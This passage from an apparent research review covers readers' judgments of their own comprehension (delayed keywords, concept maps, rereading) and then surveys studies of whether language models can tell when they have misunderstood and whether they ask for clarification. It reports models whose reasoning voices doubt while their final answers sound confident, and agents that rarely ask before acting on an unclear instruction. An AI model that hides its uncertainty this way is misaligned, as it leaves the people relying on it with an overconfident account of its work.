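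Together, the three delayed exercises had an effect on comprehension of −0.03 in school students and −0.05 in university students. This agrees with the equal scores on the first test in the 2003 experiment. Writing about a text after a delay seems to help readers judge how well they understood it without improving their understanding. Readers who want both may do better with concept maps, though these take a lot of training.

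Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which could make all these exercises look better than they are. When the researchers plotted each study's effect against its precision, they found a gap where small studies with weak results would be expected. Filling the gap with four imaginary studies lowers the overall effect only from 0.46 to 0.41. It would take 843 unpublished studies with an effect of zero to make the average non-significant, far more than the threshold of 140 under a common guideline. This last check is lenient because it assumes the missing studies found no effect on average. If some of them found that the exercises did harm, fewer would be enough.

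Telling readers what kind of test to expect is the only method in the table that involves no extra work with the text. In the experiments by Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, readers' judgments otherwise predicted the memory test better than the inference test. But when a further group learned that the test would require inferences and saw sample questions about practice texts, their judgments predicted the inference test better. This worked even when readers learned about the test only after they had finished reading, so it cannot have depended on reading the texts differently. They apparently already had useful cues but ignored them because they thought that understanding a text meant remembering what it said.

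Later results on test expectations are less clear. In an experiment with 131 students, Brasfield predicted that expecting a comprehension test would make students' judgments more accurate, that accurate judgments would lead them to choose better texts to reread, and that those choices would improve their scores. The results did not support this sequence as a whole. More accurate judges did choose differently and score higher, so the unsupported step was either from expectation to accuracy or from choice of texts to final scores.

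Concept maps, like keywords, seem to depend on the reader's own effort. Seventh-graders who drew their own maps judged their understanding more accurately than those who did no exercise, but pupils who received finished maps did not. A finished map may explain the text very well, but it doesn't show readers how hard they would have found it to make the connections themselves.

Rereading probably helps because following a text for the first time can take up most of a reader's attention, leaving little for noticing problems. Consistent with this, one experiment found that rereading mainly helped people with low working-memory capacity or weak reading skills, and made their judgments as accurate as those of the other readers. Several other studies found that rereading did not help, or that accuracy was low even after rereading.

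The result for self-explaining comes from only two studies, one with a clear benefit and one with a slightly negative effect. The studies used similar students, texts and procedures, so it is hard to say why their results differ. In the study with the negative effect, self-explaining tended to make readers less likely to use comprehension-based cues. Reading and explaining at the same time may have been too much for them. Studies that combined self-explaining with a second reading found an improvement, which fits this interpretation.

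### Mixed results in children

De Bruin, Thiede and colleagues (2011), in *Generating Keywords Improves Metacomprehension and Self-Regulation in Elementary and Middle School Children*, tried delayed keywords with 94 American seventh-graders, and then with 85 fourth-graders and 66 sixth-graders in the Netherlands. The children read five or six texts of about 300 to 350 words, predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each, took the tests, and marked the texts they wanted to study again.

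| Grade (age) | Relative accuracy without keywords | Relative accuracy with delayed keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (9–10) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Sixth (11–12) | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Seventh (12–13) | −0.01 | 0.27 |

Without keywords, the older children's predictions had no relation to how well they did. Delayed keywords gave them some ability to tell which texts they had understood better, though less than adults often show. The keywords lowered the fourth-graders' predictions but did not help them make this distinction.

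The fourth-graders' choices are the more worrying part of the result. After writing keywords, they followed their predictions more closely when marking texts to study again, but those predictions had not become more accurate. The gamma between prediction and choice went from −0.10 to −0.40 in fourth-graders and from −0.23 to −0.67 in sixth-graders. The experiment did not include rereading, but if it had, the fourth-graders would often have reread the wrong texts.

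De Bruin and colleagues suspect that poor keywords were the problem. Children begin to recognize a text's structure and pick out its important ideas around fifth grade. Younger children may list five minor facts about elephants and take the full list as a sign that they understood the text. The researchers had given the children an example but no practice, so training might help.

Age does not fully explain the differences, because results for older children vary too. Engelen and colleagues found no benefit from delayed keywords or delayed summaries in Dutch sixth-graders. In *Effects of Keyword Generation and Peer Collaboration on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Pao (2014) found no benefit from keywords in middle-school students. In the meta-analysis, the delayed exercises combined had an effect of 0.31 in school students and 0.62 in university students, a difference that narrowly missed statistical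 significance. For keywords alone, the effect of 0.27 in school students was only borderline significant.

### Better ranking without less bias

Thiede took part in nearly all the early experiments on delayed keywords, so independent replications are important. FORRT's *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one, by Waldeyer and Roelle (2020), and counts it as successful.

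In that experiment, 108 students at a German university read four texts, on thunderstorms, the crusades, pupils' beliefs about their academic ability, and the response of nerve cells to stress. Two groups then wrote five keywords for each text, while a control group took a six-minute break. The break corrected a weakness in earlier studies, in which students who wrote no keywords had generally made their judgments sooner. The keyword groups ranked their understanding of the texts more accurately, but keywords accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy that other factors left unexplained, a much weaker result than the one from 2003.

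Waldeyer and Roelle also measured bias, which earlier keyword studies had mostly ignored, and found, as they had expected, that keywords did not reduce it. A reader who quickly finds five keywords for a text on the crusades but struggles to find three for one on thunderstorms has good evidence about which text they understood better. But the reader cannot tell from this whether five quick keywords correspond to answering 60 percent of the questions correctly or 90 percent. This matters to anyone who has to decide from a single level of confidence whether to ask for clarification.

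However, the finding on bias is weaker evidence than the finding on ranking. The students rated their understanding from 1 to 5 while the test had 20 points, so the researchers had to convert both to standard scores before subtracting one from the other. If they standardized across the whole sample, as is usual, the average bias over all students is zero whatever the students believed. The measure can then show that one group was more confident than another for the same performance, but not that everyone was overconfident.

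Lippmann, Danielson and colleagues (2020) found in *Effects of keyword tasks and biasing titles on metacognitive monitoring and recall* that students who wrote keywords immediately overestimated their learning more than students who wrote them after a delay. The 213 American students read six texts, each covering two subtopics under a title that fitted only one of them or neither. A text about marine chronometers and radio navigation, for example, might be called "Marine Chronometers", "Radio Navigation" or "Lunar Tides". Since every student wrote keywords, the study does not show that delayed keywords reduce overestimation. Immediate keywords may have increased it by making every text seem well learned.

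The better judgments also did not help the students much in this experiment. Both groups recalled more after rereading, but the delayed-keyword group did not use its rereading more effectively. Only the immediate-keyword group used it to catch up on information far from the title. The test asked students to write down what they remembered, whereas half of the questions in the 2003 experiment required inferences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more accurate monitoring always leads to better control.

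Showing readers a good answer can help them judge their level of understanding. One of Waldeyer and Roelle's keyword groups judged its understanding, compared its keywords with a list by experts, and then judged again. The experts' list for the thunderstorm text included "lightning", "electric fields" and "cloud formation", so a student who had written "clouds" was close, while "ice crystals" matched nothing on the list. The comparison further improved the students' ranking and made their judgments follow the quality of their keywords more closely, but it also made the students underconfident. They may have seen how many of the experts' words they had missed and mistaken a different choice of words for a failure to understand.

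The employee with the newsletter could not have seen her mistake from her own keywords alone, but if the manager had written "former customers" and "mailing list" next to her "backup" and "data loss", either of them could have seen it. In the experiment, the expert keywords also gave the students a fair idea of what the test would cover, because Waldeyer and Roelle had matched each of the five test questions on a text to one of these keywords. This may explain part of the gain.

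## What language models can tell about their own understanding

When the shop manager asks an agent to archive the inactive customer accounts, the agent may well begin its reply with "I understand." That statement could be based on an internal signal, something in the model's processing that varies with how well it is handling the text. It could also be based on features any reader can see, such as the text's length or lack of technical terms. Or it could be a habit, since models learn from many conversations in which an assistant replies "Understood" before starting work, and they can produce the same word whether or not they have understood.

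Like a reader's judgment, a model's statement about whether it has understood an instruction is only as reliable as the cue it is based on. A statement made out of habit is useless because it is the same for every instruction. Visible features of the text can be a good guide on average, but they do not show that a particular model has misread it, whereas a signal inside the model might.

If a model's reports or choices track its performance, they are more than a habit. Researchers can then subtract the part that the instruction's visible features predict and check whether anything is left. A stricter test is to check whether the reports describe a second model equally well. If they do, they contain no information available only to the first model.

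### Choices instead of reports

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids self-reports because models are trained on so much human writing about inner states that they can imitate it convincingly. Its experiments adapt methods from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right answers as possible, and the prompt shows how well the teammate did on earlier questions. The model had already answered the same questions in a separate test, so Ackerman could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong. There were 447 science questions and 500 questions on obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

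A model could do well at this game without any internal signal, just by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for subject, answer type, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, many models were still more likely to answer questions they had previously got right. But the remaining correlation did not exceed 0.3 for any of 17 models on any of the four question sets, and few models showed it on all four.

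This measure is hard on the models, because even a real signal of confidence may be a poor guide to which answers are correct. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answer options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

With four options, entropy is 0.24 bits when a model puts 97 percent on one option and 1 percent on each of the others, and 2 bits when it puts 25 percent on each. The correlation between entropy in the first test and the later decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So some models' choices reflected their own uncertainty, beyond what the visible features explain.

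The models did not use their own uncertainty very well, though, when deciding whether to delegate. Signs of difficulty in the question often influenced the decision at least as much, and nearly 30 percent of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for example, delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team answered more questions correctly than its better player would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions unprompted, and its explanations often contradicted one another, as one would expect if they were a habit of speech.

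The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its old answer. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that this answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have answered. Since some answers change anyway, Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the old answer had merely got lost in transmission. If c is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

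(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 percent in the game scores 0.5, about the same as the best models. Ackerman also checked whether models could have got their scores by guessing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only three models, all from OpenAI, had scores on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

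The newest models in these experiments date from August 2025. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so today's models may well do better.

### Comparison with a near-identical model

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) used the stricter test on 21 open models. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can directly check whether it gives "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here." They can also ask it which sentence is better English. If the model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

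But every model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, so a better match with itself proves little. Song and colleagues therefore controlled for how similar the models were, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They compared the models on 294 pairs of sentences that had produced some disagreement, and then on predicting the next word in encyclopedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

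The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, but their answers predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language therefore seems to be partly separate from the knowledge it uses to produce language.

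These results do not contradict Ackerman's. Song and colleagues tested what models report about their knowledge of language, whereas Ackerman tested whether models' choices reflect uncertainty about an answer. Ackerman controlled for visible features but did not compare near-identical models, so part of the remaining correlation may reflect which questions are hard for models in general. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might be able to introspect. Near-identical models also differ so little that their self-reports have few differences to reflect. A good next experiment would have near-identical models play the Delegate Game and test whether each delegates the questions that it gets wrong and the other gets right.

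The accuracy of the agent's report matters more to the shop manager than whether the report comes from introspection. But if another model could judge the agent's understanding just as well, the manager has no special reason to trust the agent's own report.

The wider literature is also divided. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. Some of the studies they review find signs of it, while others conclude that models are still far from making effective judgments of confidence. Comparing models is difficult because one that is better at a task may also look like a better judge of itself. Some researchers therefore use a ratio from the psychology of perception,

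M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

where d′ measures performance on the task and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at judging itself. Liu and colleagues report that reflective reasoning is associated with higher accuracy, but they also describe a study in which reasoning models reinforced their errors by reflecting on them and remained highly confident. In the Delegate Game, models that reasoned before answering did worse on the entropy measure. Ackerman points out that such models are usually nearly certain of their answer by the time they give it, so there is little variation in entropy to correlate with anything. If the same happens with instructions, an agent that has reasoned for several paragraphs on the assumption that "inactive" means no recent login may no longer show any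 doubt about that assumption.

### Ratings other than confidence

Most studies ask models only for their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales. Four scales covered effort, ability, understanding and confidence, and the other three were more emotional, such as how pleasant the task was.

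Ratings of effort and ability usually distinguished failures from successes better than ratings of confidence did. Measured by area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50 percent, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on model type and task difficulty. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results slightly exaggerates this advantage. Effort was most informative for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more informative for recalling facts.

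It is unclear what a model's rating of its own effort measures, but it seems to reflect more than how hard the task looks. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, a difference that the text of the tasks cannot explain. The competence ratings also largely kept their predictive value after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to introspection.

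The study compared the rating of understanding with whether the answer was correct, not with whether the model had read the question as intended. Yet this rating sounds closest to what the shop manager would want to know.

In a further experiment, the models could decline to answer. Without an instruction to reflect first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 32.2 percent of the questions it answered. This rose to 35.2 percent when it first reflected on its confidence and to 39.4 percent when it reflected on the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.5 to 53.0 percent when it reflected on effort. Its advance ratings had become more informative, but it rarely acted on them.

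### A harness that acts on the ratings

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between monitoring and control in nine models. The models were generally more accurate when they were more confident, but they did not consistently reason longer about problems they were unsure of. The researchers therefore built a harness to handle control, based on Nelson and Narens's two-level framework.

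Cao and colleagues first ask a model to score, from 0 to 1, whether it feels it knows the answer to a problem, and tell it not to calculate anything at this stage. The model then solves the problem, scores its confidence in the solution and gives a reason. They call this second score a judgment of learning, though psychologists use that term for predictions of later recall.

A small classifier uses the two scores to decide whether to accept the solution or try again. It is trained separately for each model on 100 practice problems, because the same score can mean different things in different models. On a new attempt, the model receives its earlier answers, scores and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate judge picks one without seeing the scores.

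Gemini 3 Flash shows why the rule has to be learned. When a problem it solved was paired with one it failed, the solved problem had the higher advance score about 82 percent of the time. But the scores differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 47 percentage points, so a fixed threshold would have worked badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to pass every test of ranking and calibration.

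With Sonnet 4.6, the harness raised accuracy on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning from 48.3 to 56.9 percent. It averaged 2.4 attempts per question and cost just under three times as much as a single attempt. Making four attempts at every question and combining them cost almost five times as much as a single attempt and reached only 53.7 percent. The harness raised accuracy from 16 to 42 percent on problems where the model had low confidence in its first solution, but lowered it from 67 to 64 percent where the model had high confidence.

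It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the model's self-assessment. On a subset of 100 questions, the full harness got 47 percent right, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 37 to 57. A version that retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, got 45.7 percent. The experiment was too small to show that using the scores to decide when to retry works better than retrying at random.

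The scores were also of little use for choosing between attempts at the same problem, although they did indicate which problems were hard for the model. Their standard deviation was 0.270 across problems, but typically only 0.048 across attempts at one problem.

### A right answer to the wrong question

Nearly all these experiments use questions with one clear meaning, so they measure confidence in an answer. Confidence in one's reading of the question is a different quantity. If we ignore the cases in which a misreading happens to produce the right result,

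P(intended result) = P(right reading) × P(right execution, given the right reading)

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the manager means the login rule, and the agent has a 98 percent chance of writing a correct query for whichever rule it follows. If it follows the login rule, the chance that the manager gets what they wanted is 0.60 × 0.98, or about 59 percent. If the agent reports 98 percent confidence, that figure is perfectly calibrated for the query but far too high as the chance that the manager gets what they wanted. Benchmarks rarely reveal this error because their questions usually have a plain meaning, so the chance of choosing the right interpretation is close to 1.

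The harness would not solve this problem either. The agent could write the login query, rate it highly and stop. If it tried again with the purchase rule, it might rate that query just as highly, since each query correctly applies its rule. The judge would then look for sound reasoning that fits the instruction and find it in both attempts.

Confidence in a reading may also depend on different evidence. Any competent reader can see that "inactive" has two possible meanings, so an agent can notice the ambiguity without introspection, by looking for a second reading. An internal signal would be most useful when the agent overlooks a word or does not know the language well, because the text may then be clear to everyone else.

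### Doubts about misread questions

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often models express doubt when they have misread a question. They gave four models 1,250 school-level maths problems in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Yoruba and Zulu. For each wrong answer, another language model judged whether the response showed a misunderstanding of the question that affected the solution. It found such misunderstandings in 83 and 84 percent of the wrong answers from two small Qwen models, and in 59 and 42 percent of those from the larger gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

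A second judge then checked the model's reasoning and final response separately for explicit doubt about the question's wording or meaning. Stock phrases such as "let me understand the problem" did not count. Often the reasoning contained doubt but the final response was confident.

One Swahili problem was about a family that adopts seven kittens. One of their cats then has three times as many kittens as they adopted, and another has 12, for a total of 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning included doubts about whether one phrase meant driving home or running a home for stray cats, and whether the seven animals were kittens or adult cats. It then took "three times" to refer to the second cat's 12 kittens and answered 55, without mentioning any doubt. The doubts that Kang and colleagues quote from its reasoning were not about the phrase that led to the wrong answer. A model's stated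 confusion can show that it is having trouble with a text without showing where it went wrong.

The rate of voiced confusion is also an incomplete measure of monitoring, because it covers only questions that the model misread. A model that complained about the wording of every question would score 100 percent, even though its complaints would not show which questions it had misread. To judge whether voiced doubt is a useful warning, one would also need to know how often the model voices it about questions it has read correctly.

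Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model can report that it has not understood. Qwen3-4B attempted each problem and then stated whether the original text had been understandable. If it answered no, it got an English translation and tried again. The table shows the percentage of the school-level problems it solved in three languages. The last column is for a version that the researchers trained to request translations while reasoning.

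| Language | Never translated | Translated if the model reports not understanding | Always translated | Trained to request translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33 | 31 | 85 | 90 |
| Yoruba | 9 | 5 | 78 | 56 |
| Zulu | 8 | 5 | 89 | 87 |

The model could solve most of the Yoruba and Zulu problems with translations, but fewer than one in ten without them. Asking it whether it had understood did not help at all. It must rarely have reported a failure to understand, because it would have received translations if it had, and its scores would have risen. On harder maths problems, the same procedure raised accuracy by about four percentage points. The model may have mistaken a difficult problem for an unclear text, though a second attempt might have helped even without a translation.

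Training worked much better. For each practice question, the researchers compared the model's four attempts at the original with four attempts at a version that included an English translation. If the translation raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, they counted the question as one the model could not reliably understand by itself. Huang and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared complete instructions with defective ones.

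The training then rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for requesting a translation when it was useful and a small penalty for requesting one when it was not. The model also learned to request translations for Yoruba and Zulu, which were not among the training languages. Its requests depended on the question, not only the language. In Yoruba, it requested a translation for 61 percent of the questions it could consistently solve only with one, but for 23 percent of those it could consistently solve without one.

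The model learned to write that "some parts are difficult for me to fully understand" before requesting a translation. The researchers wrote this sentence, so the model is repeating a phrase it was taught. The phrase is still informative, because training taught the model to use it mainly where translation helps. Training a model to do the same with the shop manager's instructions would be harder, because Kang and colleagues had a reliable English version of every practice question, but nobody has a record of what each manager meant by "inactive".

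## Recognising an unclear instruction but not asking about it

An agent might notice that "inactive" has two meanings and still archive the accounts without asking the manager which one was meant. Su and Cardie (2026) conclude in *Knowing but Not Showing* that language models can recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask what the user meant. If this is right, the problem is in the models' control rather than their monitoring, and encouraging them to ask might be enough. If they cannot tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, encouragement will mostly produce unnecessary questions.

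### Ten models and a thousand questions

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries that people had checked for multiple readings. Of these, 425 had a single reading and 575 were ambiguous. For example, the question of when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018 has different answers in the United States and Britain. Ten models answered the questions, and another model judged whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate test, the same ten models read a definition of ambiguity and labelled each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. All figures in the table are percentages.

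| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 52 | 62 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 62 | 59 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 6 | 55 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 61 | 52 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 49 | 56 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 | 41 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
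| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 30 | 62 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 62 | 54 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 68 | 51 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 63 | 52 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models recognized between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous questions. When they just had to answer the same questions, they almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, for about 5 percent of the questions.

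But a model that called every question ambiguous would recognize 100 percent of the ambiguous ones, and many of these models went some way in that direction. GPT-4o, which recognized the most, also called 62 percent of the clear questions ambiguous. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of question:

balanced accuracy = (share of ambiguous questions called ambiguous + share of clear questions called clear) / 2

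The ten models average 56 percent, and the best reaches 62 percent. Guessing or giving the same label every time would score 50 percent. Most of the models' apparent ability to recognise ambiguity comes from a readiness to call things ambiguous.

GPT-4 looks like an exception, because it called few questions of either kind ambiguous. To separate a model's readiness to say "ambiguous" from its ability to tell the two kinds apart, one can compute d′, the measure of task performance in the M-ratio:

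d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of ambiguous questions the model calls ambiguous, F is the share of clear questions it calls ambiguous, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. GPT-4 (0.53), GPT-4o (0.55), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.63) and GPT-4.1 (0.65) are about equally good at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, although the share of ambiguous questions they recognized ranges from 15 to 80 percent. If the usual assumptions behind d′ hold, these models would pick out the ambiguous question in about two of every three pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question, which is barely better than readers do when they rank texts by how well they have understood them. The other six models did worse.

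If GPT-4.1 could ask needlessly about 5 percent of clear questions, its d′ of 0.65 would let it ask about 16 percent of ambiguous ones. It actually asked about 0.3 percent. Its weak monitoring therefore explains why it could not have asked about most ambiguous questions without also asking needlessly about many clear ones, but not why it hardly asked at all. The title is right that some knowledge stays hidden, though much less than the recognition rates suggest.

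### Problems with the yardstick

The human labels may be unfair to the models, because AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has one reading given retrieved Wikipedia passages, which the models in the table did not see. When Su and Cardie also ran every test with the passages supplied, balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, to an average of 60 percent, but the models asked even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 2.4 percent of the ambiguous questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.3 percent.

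Su and Cardie suggest that the models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. The passages did raise the models' average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 percent. But a passage about the American series doesn't show that the user lives in America.

A question can also be ambiguous to people but not to a particular model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings an input permits from those a model can produce with the knowledge it has. A model with no knowledge of the British *MasterChef Junior*, for example, has no second reading to ask about. Even when models correctly called a question ambiguous, they cited names shared by several people or things more often than humans did, and cited missing scope less often, as in a question about where the fighting in the First World War took place.

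A model can also show that it has noticed an ambiguity without asking about it. An answer that begins "In the American version, ..." reveals the model's assumption, and for a factual question this may serve the user better than a delay. Su and Cardie's categories count such a response as an answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, has a separate category for responses that state an assumption and then proceed. Researchers could use that category to measure how often models recognise an unclear instruction without revealing this to the user.

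The judge model also made mistakes. It found an answer in 99.5 percent of GPT-4.1's responses to clear questions and found no refusals or clarifying questions, so it should have marked 99.5 percent as containing only an answer, but it marked 93.4 percent. Errors of this size make comparing Haiku's 4.9 percent with its 5.4 percent pointless, but they hardly weaken the finding that models rarely ask.

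Finally, the rates may not hold for current models, because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The text and main tables name Claude 3.5 models, but one appendix table lists the Claude 4.5 versions from autumn 2025.

### A game with three possible readings

In open conversation, it is hard to determine when a listener ought to ask for clarification. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with a fixed set of possible interpretations. The model sees three grids, each with nine coloured squares, and has to pick the one that matches a person's description, such as "Bottom left is bright pink." The researchers know which grid the speaker meant and how similar the three grids are, so they can check whether a model asks for clarification when it would otherwise pick the wrong one.

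Three models played first without being able to ask questions, then with an instruction to ask whenever they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked in 13 percent of rounds, and more often when the grids were similar. Without asking, it had been right in 91 percent of all rounds but in only 71 percent of those it later asked about. By these figures, it asked about roughly 40 percent of the rounds it had originally got wrong, compared with 13 percent if it had asked at random.

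Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24 percent of rounds, and its questions covered about 23 percent of its errors, roughly what random asking would have covered. On the full set of games, which GPT-5-mini did not play, the figure was about 31 percent. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked. The instruction required the models to ask when uncertain, so they cannot have failed to ask because questions seemed unwelcome.

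One of the researchers then answered the larger Qwen model's 116 questions. Only 42 percent of them were relevant to the choice. Many were as general as asking which grid the speaker meant, and she answered those by describing the grid again more clearly. Even so, the model's accuracy on these rounds went from 78 to 74 percent, a difference of only four rounds, while its answers became slightly more consistent, a sign of greater confidence.

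### Vague and complete coding tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair software. They took 500 reports of problems in real programs. Human reviewers had found every report complete enough to work from. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report that left out the details an agent would need. Tests of the repaired program showed whether the agent had succeeded.

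Asking clearly helped. When the researchers made agents question a simulated user who had the full report, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own. The largest improvement over working from the summary alone was 74 percent. The simulated user was perhaps more helpful than a real one, since it also knew which files needed changing. DeepSeek-v2 solved 13 percent of the problems when it learned which files to change and under 5 percent when it did not.

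Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they gained a similar amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the program first and asked only what they could not find there, while Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately.

To test whether agents could tell when to ask questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them either the complete or the vague version of a report and made asking optional. In the neutral prompt, the researchers allowed questions if anything was unclear. In the moderate prompt, they told agents to check carefully for missing information, and in the strong prompt, they told them that success depended on having every relevant detail. Each cell shows the percentage of vague reports the agent asked about, followed by the percentage of complete reports.

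| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

If a prompt only makes an agent more willing to ask, the agent should ask more about complete reports as well as vague ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so, although it still asked far more about the vague ones. Under the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more about vague reports but not about complete ones, so the prompt seems to have improved its judgment and not just its willingness to ask. Llama became much readier to ask about every report, which shows control over asking without monitoring of whether a question was needed. DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more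 the prompt encouraged it, and the study does not explain why.

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, although it was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers later added a compulsory phase in which it could only ask questions, it obtained more information than any other model. It could evidently formulate questions, but did so only when required.

These vague reports were unusually easy to spot. The summaries left out code and error messages, so an agent could have recognized many of them by appearance. Claude Sonnet 4 might do much worse with an instruction like "Archive the inactive customer accounts", which has nothing visibly missing.

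### Knowing that something is missing

An agent that realizes it lacks information still has to work out what to ask and when to stop asking. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard University, tested this on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. It measures how incomplete a problem is by k, the smallest number of missing facts that together are certain to settle the answer. Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Being certain which it is takes three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. So k = 3, although if the animal is a shark, knowing that it has gills is enough.

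In the logic problems, models had to say how many facts were missing, from none to four, or that they were not sure. They chose "none" for only 0.6 percent of the incomplete problems. This low rate alone does not show excellent monitoring because, like the recognition rates for ambiguous questions, it leaves out false alarms.

The models did poorly on the more demanding tasks. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40 percent of cases, and telling the models how many to pick helped only modestly. They also often stopped asking before they had enough information. The models solved the logic problems when given all the missing facts, so their reasoning ability was not the obstacle.

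The manager's instruction has a k of 2 if the agent needs to know both what "inactive" means and what archiving should involve. An agent that asks about only one of them would still count as having asked a clarifying question.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Whether a model said that information was missing had almost no relation to whether it eventually got enough. Naming the specific missing facts did predict success, even after controls for difficulty and reasoning length. A general remark that a request is unclear may therefore be weak evidence that a model is monitoring its own understanding.

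### How people handle unclear instructions

People often don't ask about ambiguities either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined 100 dialogues from a building game in which an architect tells a builder where to place coloured blocks. The players asked 182 clarification questions, mostly about the task, such as which way the blocks should face or what colour they should be. They hardly ever asked what an unclear expression referred to. In 16 places, an expression such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the scene, and no builder asked about any of them at the time.

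Madge and colleagues tested six language models or prompting methods in the same positions. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, asked about five of the 16 unclear expressions. The models were told to ask a question whenever something might be unclear, which may explain some of these questions. Madge and colleagues also conclude that models ask less than people about the task, but the evidence for this is weaker because they counted relevant questions only for the 16 expressions. For the task they give examples, and in several of these the model asked much the same thing as the human builder.

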